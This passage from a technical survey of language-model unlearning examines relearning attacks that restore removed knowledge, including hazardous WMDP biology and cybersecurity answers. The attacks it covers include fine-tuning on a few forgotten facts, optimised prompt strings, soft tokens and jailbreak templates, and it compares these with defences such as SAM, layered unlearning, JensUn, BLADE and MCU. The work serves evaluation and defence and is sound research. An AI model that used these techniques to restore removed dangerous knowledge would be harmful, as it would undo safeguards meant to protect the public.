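Training could have reached the same scores by lowering every a_i by 6 and leaving b alone, but the model would have moved a distance of 18. Gradient ascent moved it a shorter distance because it changed b, the shared number. Relearning four facts brought the model back to within 1.9 of the original.

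Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern in their image classifiers. The methods whose forgotten pictures came back almost completely had moved the weights only a little, and the methods that had moved them farther were more resistant. The researchers also tested mixtures of the two models,

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

for values of α from 0 to 1. Between the original and the retrained model, accuracy collapses on the way. For the methods that were easy to reverse there was often no such barrier, so the unlearned model was in effect still a neighbour of the original. Of the two measures, distance predicted resistance better. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

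That trade-off suggests a problem with using distance as evidence, since adding random noise to a model's weights can also move it far from the original. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues checked how well distance predicts relearning in 30 unlearned language models that still worked. The rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models farther from the original always recovered less. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, it was only −0.17.

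They argue that it matters more which weights have moved. In a layer that multiplies its inputs x_j by weights W_ij, the gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=g_i\,x_j$$

where g_i is the gradient for the layer's i-th output. If an input is active on the forgotten texts but silent on the retain set, x_j is zero throughout retain-set training, and that training can't undo a change to W_ij. A score based on this idea, which compares the changed weights with those that matter most for each set, had a correlation of −0.78 with recovery. It fell only to −0.74 when Chen, Hsieh and colleagues left out the models made with their own unlearning method. The score mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that fine-tune all of them, and is much worse at ranking the fine-tuning methods. The argument is also weaker against a tester who has some of the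 forget set, because those texts make the silent inputs active again.

Xu and colleagues measured movement in the activations instead. For each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, and computed how far the average activation had shifted in that plane:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert p_l^{\text{new}}-p_l^{\text{original}}\rVert$$

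where L is the number of layers and p_l is the average position at layer l. In the reversible run with gradient ascent, drift was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after relearning, much like the return from 5.7 to 1.9 in the nine-fact model. In the irreversible run it was 133 and remained at 105. So drift distinguished the two ruined models before any relearning, which accuracy could not do.

However, drift values mean little when compared across models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a drift of only 1.8 when its accuracy on the forget set was practically zero, while Qwen3-14B had a drift of 26 when it still scored 75%. Large drift also tends to extend beyond the forget set. In the irreversible run, activations on the retain set had moved almost as far as those on the forget set.

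More internal change can even go together with more recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning on WMDP and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between recovery and internal change on the forgotten subject. Versions that unlearning had barely altered had nothing to regain. The RMU version had changed mainly in how it handled the forgotten subject, and its accuracy rose by 27 percentage points after modest relearning. The versions with large changes everywhere recovered little, but they had also stopped working on other subjects. A tester who sees no recovery therefore has to check whether the model still works on other subjects.

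## Recovered or taught again: what a relearning result proves

Suppose that relearning makes an unlearned model answer "Trieste" again. To conclude that Maran's birthplace was in the weights all along, the tester needs three premises:

1. The model couldn't give the answer before the extra training and can give it afterwards.
2. The extra training didn't supply the answer, either outright or through text that makes it easy to infer.
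3. A model that never saw the forgotten facts doesn't reach the same score after the same training.

If all three are true, the answer can only have come from the unlearned model's weights, so the unlearning method did not remove it.

If a model gives the removed answer again after fine-tuning, that alone proves little, because fine-tuning can teach new facts as well as bring out old ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that both kinds of fine-tuning can start from the same score and improve with more data, so accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate them. Comparing the model with a control that never trained on the removed facts separates the two, because whatever the control gains must come from the fine-tuning in the test.

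### Retraining on the forget set

If the relearning text is the forget set, it contains the word "Trieste", and a model that had lost every trace of Maran could learn her birthplace from it. This is reteaching, because the test supplies the information whose return it is meant to detect. Researchers still use such tests. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method of that name, fine-tunes unlearned models once on the whole forget set and reports the percentage drop in their overall score. Both BLADE and a rival method did badly. But the formula compares each model only with the same model before fine-tuning, so it can't separate what the model had kept from what it had just learned.

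The earlier relearning experiments differ in the same two respects:

| Experiment | Relearning text | Did the text contain the answers? | Control that never saw the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, main runs | Some or all of the forget set | Yes | None |
| Dorna and colleagues | The forget set | Yes | Retrained model |
| Łucki and colleagues | Five forget-set texts, or ten from the retain set | At most a few | None |
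| Doshi and Stickland | Ordinary web text | Probably very few | None |
| Siddiqui and colleagues (images) | The retain set | No | Retrained model |
| Chen, Hsieh and colleagues | The retain set, the forget set, or both | Only in the forget set | Retrained model |

A control can make even a test on the forget set informative. Dorna and colleagues retrain both the unlearned and the retrained model on it and compute

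$$\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retrained}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\;1\right)$$

where Δ is the gain in score. If the retrained model gains 10 points and the unlearned model 40, the result is 0.25, and reteaching accounts for only about 10 of the 40 points. For word overlap on TOFU, the result was 0.48, and many unlearned models learned the facts faster than the retrained model did.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* changes the formula to penalise a difference in either direction:

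$$R=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}-\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}|+|\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}$$

On the same benchmark, word overlap now scored 0.20, which is the score a model gets if it gains about nine times as much as the control.

Unlearned models can also relearn more slowly than the control. *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned image generators on 20 examples of what they had forgotten. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced fewer forgotten images than the retrained model, but with celebrity faces every one produced more. Each figure comes from a single run, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a method on one dataset.

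Faster relearning shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but it doesn't necessarily show that the weights contain the answer. The model might still have a well-developed representation of Maran and learn any birthplace for her quickly, including a false one. Comparing how quickly it learns a false birthplace, "Gorizia", with how quickly it relearns the true one would help to tell these cases apart.

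### When other facts give the answer away

Relearning text that leaves out the test answers can still raise a model's accuracy on the test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so the rise must have come from the training.

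Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental regularities in TOFU, but don't say what those regularities are. The wrong options may share a style that makes them easy to spot, or names may hint at birthplaces. In either case, if a tester trains an unlearned model on some TOFU authors and its scores on others improve, the tester can't attribute the whole gain to residual knowledge.

The size of this problem depends on the type of question. Without knowing the facts, a model can easily get better at choosing among four options, but it would have much more trouble producing a title such as "Le Petit Sultan", which Hu and colleagues got their model to write again. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues had models complete whole TOFU answers, training on retain data hardly helped the retrained model. So the regularities that Feng and colleagues found don't explain every recovery on TOFU.

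The retain set can also contain the facts that the model is supposed to forget. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, used software to extract facts from MUSE and match them across its forget and retain sets. The retain set contained 7,851 of the 24,763 facts in the forget set (32%) for the news articles, and 13,869 of 41,123 (34%) for the Harry Potter material. These counts are rough, because a manual check found that only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. But they show that relearning on the retain set can directly teach some of the "forgotten" answers. A retrained model already has these facts, which is another reason to include one.

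### When the score depends on the format

A program can score a multiple-choice question in two ways. It can ask which letter the model considers most probable, or which answer text:

$$\hat\ell=\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}P(\ell\mid p),\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\ldots,a_4\}}\frac{\log P(a\mid q)}{|a|}$$

Here q is the question alone, p is the question followed by the four lettered options, and |a| is the length of an answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. The models returned to about the original model's accuracy when scored by letters, but not when scored by answer text, where those unlearned with NPO fell especially short.

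Relearning also depended on the format of the training text. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned running text, then retrained each in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning.

They conclude that such results are inconclusive. That is right for a tester who wants to know what users will see, since someone who asks for an explanation needs more than a multiple-choice letter. The disagreement matters less if the question is only whether the knowledge was removed. If a model reliably picks the right letter and a control model never trained on the material can't, the first model's weights contain information about the answer, even if it can no longer write the answer out.

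### Prompts that have room for the answers

A prompt can also reteach a model. Łucki and colleagues searched automatically for a 100-token string that would make the unlearned Zephyr-7B answer a question placed after it. They optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, and it raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues ask whether the string could have contained the answers.

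The test has just under 1,300 questions. Specifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to about

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55=1430\text{ bits}$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so choosing one token provides log₂ 32,000, or almost 15 bits. A string of 100 tokens can therefore hold

$$100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\text{ bits}$$

The string has just enough room. The first figure is somewhat too high, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Someone who knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 55%, and 40% of the answers take up only 1,040 bits.

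But a prompt with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The answers to fewer than ten questions total less than 20 bits, so the search could not have copied hundreds of other answers from its examples. It also used the original model's internal activity as a guide, which could have supplied more information, but only on those few examples. The calculation shows that reteaching by prompt isn't impossible, but not that it happened.

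Feng and colleagues therefore tried to produce the effect. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it overfitted, then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a string. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% when placed before the test questions. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge of the test.

The experiment also lacks a never-trained control, which is the weakness it is meant to expose. The ordinary model had learned some biology in pretraining, and the string may have helped it use that knowledge. A string optimised on the ordinary model would have been a useful comparison. Still, an optimised prompt can add 14 points to a model that has undergone no unlearning, so gains of this size from such prompts are weak evidence of residual knowledge.

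#### Soft tokens

A stronger version of this attack gives unambiguous evidence of reteaching. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers. Someone with access to the weights can insert a list directly, even one that matches no token in the model's vocabulary. Such a list is called a soft token. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised soft tokens until a model produced a chosen answer, and counted how many they needed. If unlearning had removed the facts, the unlearned models should have needed more soft tokens than the model that still had them.

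| Version of Llama-2-7B | Average number of soft tokens per TOFU answer |
|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 |
| After each of seven unlearning methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

The attack "recovered" invented biographies from a model that had never seen them as easily as from one that had, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Chen, Xu and colleagues also made the models write strings of random characters. One soft token could make a model write 150 characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten could make it write more than 400.

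This is less surprising given how much information a soft token can hold. In Llama-2-7B, one consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. A random string of 150 characters, drawn from the 94 they used, contains about 980 bits.

This attack optimises soft tokens to produce the answer, so the attacker must already know it. That objection is much weaker if the attacker optimises the tokens on some forgotten facts and tests them on others, provided the facts are independent.

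### Splitting independent facts

Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiment relies on that independence. They start with facts that are no help in guessing one another and randomly divide them into a training group, T, and a test group, V. A developer applies an unlearning method to both groups, and then an attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. If Maran's birth year is in V, the attacker may train on the birth years of hundreds of other people but not on hers. Training on T can reverse a general tendency to withhold birth years, but it can't teach the model Maran's birth year.

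They measure the result as

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}$$

The original model gets the same extra training, so it has the same chance to become better at the test format.

Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. T had 628 questions and V had 157. Unlearning used ordinary sentences stating the facts, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so undoing a change tied to one format would not be enough. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, recorded accuracy after each of six passes through T, and kept the highest. They repeated this with a second choice of V and averaged the two results.

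The study compared three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on every wrong option for each question. Each method's strength was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%.

| Facts | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
| General knowledge in different subjects | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
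| WMDP questions, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
| Birth years of people with random names | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two |

The results for pretrained facts also held under aggressive unlearning. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the years. It often did so even when they left out the retain term.

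*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports a later experiment that used the same split with Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lowered accuracy on the historical years from 68.4% to 33.0%, and training on T then raised it to 64.3%.

#### The never-trained control

To check that the birth years were independent, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the difference probably comes from taking the best of many measurements on only 157 questions.

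The recovery rate formula doesn't subtract correct guesses, so even the never-trained model would have a rate well above zero. If the original model's accuracy was about 98%, as it was in a related experiment with the same kind of data, the never-trained model's recovery rate would be 31.2/98, or 32%. If that is right, a rate under 35% is hardly distinguishable from the never-trained model's, and the attack recovered almost nothing for two of the three methods.

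*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reuses the test but replaces the ratio with a difference, the accuracy after retraining minus the accuracy just after unlearning. On the historical years above, RMU would score about 31 points. But a method that barely lowers accuracy also scores well, because it leaves little to recover. The accuracies of the unlearned, original and never-trained models after the same retraining are more informative than either the ratio or the difference.

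The never-trained control exists only for the birth years. No version of Llama 3 was pretrained without material on the 20th century, so for the other datasets, the questions' independence from one another depends on how Deeb and Roger chose them. They cut WMDP from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, removing overlaps such as two questions about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The answer choices for the historical questions are years close together, such as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 for the accession of Juan Carlos I of Spain, so a general sense of history helps little.

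Residual knowledge is a far more plausible explanation for the recovery than tricks for choosing options. Training on T may still have taught the model a few such tricks, as it did for Phi-1.5, but they would have to bring the unlearned model almost exactly back to the original's accuracy, with three methods on three kinds of facts. For the birth years, RMU's high recovery rate satisfies all three premises, including the control.

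The first version of the experiment had a mistake. A few random names appeared twice with different birth years, and with that dataset retraining did recover the facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why so few duplicates mattered so much, since a second birth year for the same name should mislead the model, but the change shows that even a small dependence between facts can affect the result.

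### Facts learned in fine-tuning

If facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining, methods that pass TOFU or MUSE may fail on a real deletion request. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse and recommend testing on pretrained facts as well. They are cautious about the explanation because they tried only one fine-tuned dataset.

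*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) adds similar evidence from models that process images and text. It compares matched sets of real faces and invented identities, and of real and fictitious landmarks. During unlearning, performance collapsed much faster on the invented sets, which the models had learned through fine-tuning. The paper suggests that invented facts are less entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge, and that many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse. The comparison measures how fast answers disappear from the output, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuned facts were gone from the weights.

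Fine-tuned facts can survive unlearning. RMU failed to remove the birth years. After relearning, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' RMU model completed TOFU answers far better than the retrained control. A failure on TOFU is therefore still informative, even though success on it may not carry over to pretrained knowledge.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer a different explanation for the high recovery rates. They ran the same fine-tuning attack after each of 50 unlearning runs and found that forgetting lasted if it hadn't damaged general performance, but was usually reversible if it had. Robustness could collapse after a disruption of only 0.1% on the retain set, and they point out that Deeb and Roger had allowed 5%. If they are right, pretrained facts are removable and the methods were too crude. Their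 explanation doesn't account for why the same limit gave such different results for the birth years, unless fine-tuned facts can be removed with less disruption.

Never-trained controls for pretrained facts are rare. *Hubble* (2025) provides them by inserting chosen texts into the pretraining data of some models and training matching standard models without those texts. Its largest models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. *Hubble* tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, and none matched the standard model on the forget set while keeping performance elsewhere. Researchers could use these pairs of models to repeat Deeb and Roger's test on pretrained facts with the control it lacked.

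### When the answers do not return

With good controls, one successful recovery refutes the claim that a method removed the information, but a failed attack doesn't prove it.

Deeb and Roger give an example of how their test could fail. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, say in different layers. Training on T would then recover only the facts in T. In the earlier two-weight model, suppose each of nine people has a separate pair of weights, with s storing the birthplace and r controlling whether it affects the answer. Unlearning sets all nine r's to zero and leaves every s intact. Retraining on four people restores their r's, but the other five stay at zero, so the model answers at chance for those five people. Someone who could read the s weights would still find all nine birthplaces.

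A negative result is more convincing if the attack is also tried on a model known to have the information. Deeb and Roger built such a model by teaching it the random birth years, changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The stored facts could not have changed, so any fact the model then failed to recall had only been hidden.

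They also used other people's birth years as the retain set, so the model had to hide some individuals and not others. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the people it was meant to forget and stayed at 82% on the rest. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten group back to 83%. The attack can therefore undo hiding that is specific to individuals, at least when all of it happens in the same half of the network. Whether it can do so when the hiding happens in separate locations is still unknown.

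Even a model that unlearning has broken may still have the information. The broken versions of Llama-3.1-8B in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* recovered almost nothing, but a version of Zephyr-7B broken by gradient ascent regained 16.5 percentage points on the forgotten subject, while its general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. Its low score before the attack could have been mistaken for evidence that the information had been removed.

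Small changes in the set-up also affect relearning results. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model answered none of 20 questions on one topic, and training it on part of the forget set recovered little beyond the facts in that training text. But the researchers also tuned a shorter unlearning run for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, and relearning on text from outside that set raised this model's accuracy to 58%.

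The best recent results on Deeb and Roger's test are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports new methods after which accuracy on the historical years stayed between 31% and 34% when the attacker trained on T, about the level of the never-trained model on the birth years. The paper explains this with an approximate formula for how much of a change in the activations the attacker has undone after t steps:

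$$\text{share undone}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t}$$

Here σ² is how strongly the model's activations normally vary in the direction of the change, and c is a constant. The new methods change directions with a small σ². With made-up numbers, if cσ² is 0.1, an attacker undoes 99% of the change in 50 steps. If σ² is a thousand times smaller, 50 steps undo only 0.5% of it, and undoing 99% takes 50,000 steps. On this formula alone, the methods make recovery slow, and the information could still be there. The paper also argues that the attacker's updates in these directions cancel out across examples, so even unlimited training would not reliably undo the change. That would protect a model against this kind of attack, whether or not its weights still contained the years.

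## Attempts to make forgetting last

A developer can always make a model forget for good by replacing every weight with a random number and training again without the forget set. This technically counts as a change made after training, so such changes are not inherently reversible. The practical question is how much of the original model a developer can keep before the forgotten answers become easy to recover. Recent proposals range from slightly adjusting the unlearning loss to rebuilding almost the entire model.

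### A flat loss around the unlearned weights

Relearning often moves the weights only a short distance. If the forget loss rises steeply around the unlearned model, a short move is enough to undo the forgetting. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older training technique, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. In 2025, Fan, Jia and colleagues adapted it to unlearning in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. The training minimises

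$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\epsilon)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where ε is a change to the weights and ρ is its maximum size. At each step, the program moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the starting point. This requires an extra gradient calculation per step.

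Suppose the forget loss at a distance d from the unlearned model is 0.1 + ½cd², where c is the curvature. With c = 1,000, a move of 0.05 raises the loss from 0.1 to 1.35. With c = 10, the same move raises it only to about 0.11, but a move of 0.5 raises it to 1.35. A flatter loss means an attacker has to move the model farther, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* used Deeb and Roger's split, in which the attacker trains on some forgotten facts and the tester asks about others. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with NPO returned to 57.1% accuracy after the attack without SAM and 57.7% with it, compared with 57.6% for the original model. On the biology questions, SAM lowered accuracy after the attack from 66.7% to 61.9%, still close to the original model's 64.0%.

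*Unlearning That Lasts* also combined NPO with SAM, and relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 15% to 58%. But even before relearning, the unlearned model's answers were much worse than the original model's, with a win rate of 0.1, where 0.5 means equal quality. The researchers acknowledge that they could not make the method work on their dataset, so their result is better evidence that SAM is hard to tune than that it always fails.

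### Separate inhibitors for separate facts

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from the idea that unlearning often adds one mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses the whole forget set, so training on a few forgotten facts removes the inhibitor for all of them. Their method tries to create several inhibitors by dividing the forget set into parts, called folds, and unlearning in stages. With folds A, B and C, the first stage unlearns A while retaining B and C, the second unlearns A and B while retaining C, and the third unlearns all three.

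The earlier model with nine facts and one shared number b shows why this could help. Let A contain five of the facts and B the other four. In the first stage, training on B's facts keeps b from falling, so the method has to lower the separate numbers of A's facts. In the second stage, b falls together with the separate numbers of B's facts. The table assumes that training on B leaves b unchanged overall in the first stage, and that only B's facts cause the changes in the second.

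| | Probability of A's answers | Probability of B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning A | 5% | 95% |
| After unlearning both | 0.04% | 5% |
| Then relearning only B | 5% | 95% |
| Or relearning only A | 95% | 99.8% |

With ordinary gradient ascent, relearning four facts brought the other five back to 86%. With this method, the other five stay at 5%. The protection works in only one direction, because A's facts start so low that relearning them also raises b enough to restore B.

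Qian and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they applied the method to RMU, using Zephyr-7B and WMDP. Acting as the attacker, they fine-tuned on every combination of folds except the full set, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text about the same material. They then recorded the best accuracy on the folds left out, where guessing would give 25%.

| Relearned fold → tested fold | Questions: RMU | Questions: layered | Text: RMU | Text: layered |
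|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C → B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B → C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

Layering protects earlier folds against training on later ones, but it doesn't protect later folds against training on earlier ones, and training on ordinary text weakens much of the protection. With SimNPO in place of RMU, the protection was weaker but more symmetric. Since the researchers assigned questions to folds at random, an attacker who collects text on the whole subject would probably have some material from fold A, which is the worst case for the defender.

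The method is also slow and hard to scale. Each fold needs its own carefully tuned unlearning stage, and with k folds the model must distinguish k(k − 1)/2 pairs of folds. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning on unrelated data.

Even a symmetric barrier would not show that the facts were gone. Deeb and Roger pointed out that their attack could miss facts hidden in separate parts of a network. Layered unlearning tries to hide facts this way, so a model trained with it could withstand the attack and still contain every fact.

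### Moving the weights away from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues used their finding that distant models resist relearning better to design new methods. These control where the weights end up as well as what the model outputs. In its simplest form, the idea is to minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{original}}\rVert^2$$

where μ sets the reward for distance (in practice, the distance term needs a limit). They report better resistance to relearning than earlier methods achieved, but in vision classifiers rather than language models.

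Distance alone can't guarantee removal. Suppose the two-weight model of Maran's birthplace had a third weight that didn't affect the answer. Moving that weight by 100 would satisfy the distance term even if s, which stores the birthplace, didn't change.

Random noise avoids this problem if it reaches every weight. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to delay relearning by repeatedly mixing the current weights with random ones like those used to start training. If each round keeps 95% of the current weights, the original values contribute 36% after 20 rounds and about 1% after 90, ignoring any training in between. Enough rounds would return the model to an untrained state, so the developer has to stop early or rebuild what was lost.

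### Bounded losses

JensUn, the method that *Unlearning That Lasts* introduced in 2025, trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forgotten questions. It differs from ordinary refusal training in its loss. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

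where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. JensUn lowers the divergence between the model's output and the refusal on the forget set, and between its output and the original model's on the retain set. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this measure has a limit in both directions.

If q is the probability of the next refusal token, the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) for ordinary refusal training and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn.

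| q | Ordinary refusal training | JensUn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

When training starts, the model's output on the retain set is identical to the original model's, so the retain term has no gradient and can't counteract changes to the model. Ordinary refusal training makes its largest changes at this point. JensUn makes smaller changes at first, which lets developers train longer without ruining the model. In the main experiment, the model trained with JensUn had a win rate of 0.48 against the original, compared with 0.36 for the model trained with the ordinary loss.

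The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as known if the model correctly answered any of many rephrasings of the question, which the original model did for 76% of the facts. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model for 600 steps, either on unrelated facts or on the retain set.

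| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Ordinary refusal loss, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The 200-step and 400-step versions of JensUn looked equally good until the researchers trained them on the retain set. Longer unlearning evidently helped, but it isn't the whole explanation, because a model unlearned with the ordinary loss for 400 steps still recovered to 51%. That run used less than a third of JensUn's learning rate, so the model's weights may have moved less. The gradient formula explains why JensUn damages the model less, but not why relearning fails.

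The fine-tuning in this test barely affected RMU, yet five examples from the forget set had been enough to undo RMU in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, which used different questions and a different answer format. The fine-tuning may therefore also have been too weak to reveal what JensUn left behind.

In a harder test, the attacker had the forgotten questions on two of the five subjects. On the other three, the JensUn model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model would have answered about 46 correctly if its accuracy on these three subjects matched its overall accuracy. When the attacker had 2 of the 20 Salem questions, the JensUn model answered none of the other 18 correctly. It answered 1 of the other 15 when the attacker had 5, and 1 of the other 10 when the attacker had 10.

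These are good results for facts learned in pretraining, where most methods have done badly. However, the counts are small, the researchers describe only one learning rate for these attacks (Deeb and Roger tried six), and the comparison doesn't include a model that never learned the facts.

#### A loss that stops at the threshold

*BLADE* (2026) uses a different bounded loss. For each token of the forgotten text, it computes

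$$\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p)\big)$$

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the model's distribution over the next token, and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With τ = 0.7 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens. Between forgetting steps, the training repairs any damage to the retain set. If that damage exceeds a limit, the retain set gets more weight.

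BLADE did very well on standard tests. On TOFU's 1% task with a 1-billion-parameter model, its composite score was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the strongest rival and 0.66 for the retrained model. The composite rewards low word overlap with the forgotten answers, and BLADE's overlap was 0.04 while the retrained model's was 0.41. BLADE therefore overshot the standard of equivalence to retraining. It sometimes answers forgotten questions with meaningless tokens, which a model never trained on text about the authors would not be expected to do.

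BLADE also resisted adversarial prompts. Two jailbreak templates succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. But after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, which partly reteaches the answers, its composite score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for the strongest rival.

The paper's explanation is that the training moves the model only far enough to remove the traces from its output. This follows from the formula, since a token stops affecting the weights once it reaches the threshold.

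BLADE's design makes removal even less likely. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, about 0.2% of the total in a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching off the added weights restores the original model, which the paper mentions as a practical advantage. A developer who publishes the original and added weights separately therefore also publishes the facts the model was meant to forget.

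### Changes in the directions that texts do not share

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* introduced Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) in May 2026. The method addresses where in the activations a change takes place. The researchers recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones for the rest. A dominant component might separate texts about computer security from other texts, while a minor one might reflect something specific to a single text.

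Under simplifying assumptions, the paper derives that unlearning changes the activations along component k by an amount that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h_{\text{unlearned}}-h_{\text{original}},\,v_k\rangle^2\big]\;\propto\;\sigma_k^2$$

up to a small error, where v_k is the component's direction and σ_k² is the variance along it. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, it typically shifts ten times as far. Relearning also reverses changes fastest along these high-variance components, and in the experiments it often undid more than 90% of the change along dominant ones and much less along minor ones.

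MCU removes the dominant part of the activations before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k$$

Here v₀ is the direction of the average activation, and the other directions are the K − 1 strongest components. If the activations are (10, 1) and the first direction is dominant, the loss depends only on the 1. Training then does little to change the 10 directly, though changes to shared weights can still affect it.

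The researchers combined MCU with two earlier ideas. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward modules until their outputs on the forget set no longer point in the original direction. Sondej and Yang's CIR removes the common directions from each weight update, whereas MCU removes them from the loss. The table gives the accuracy after relearning, measured on facts that were not in the attacker's training text.

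| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Historical years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |

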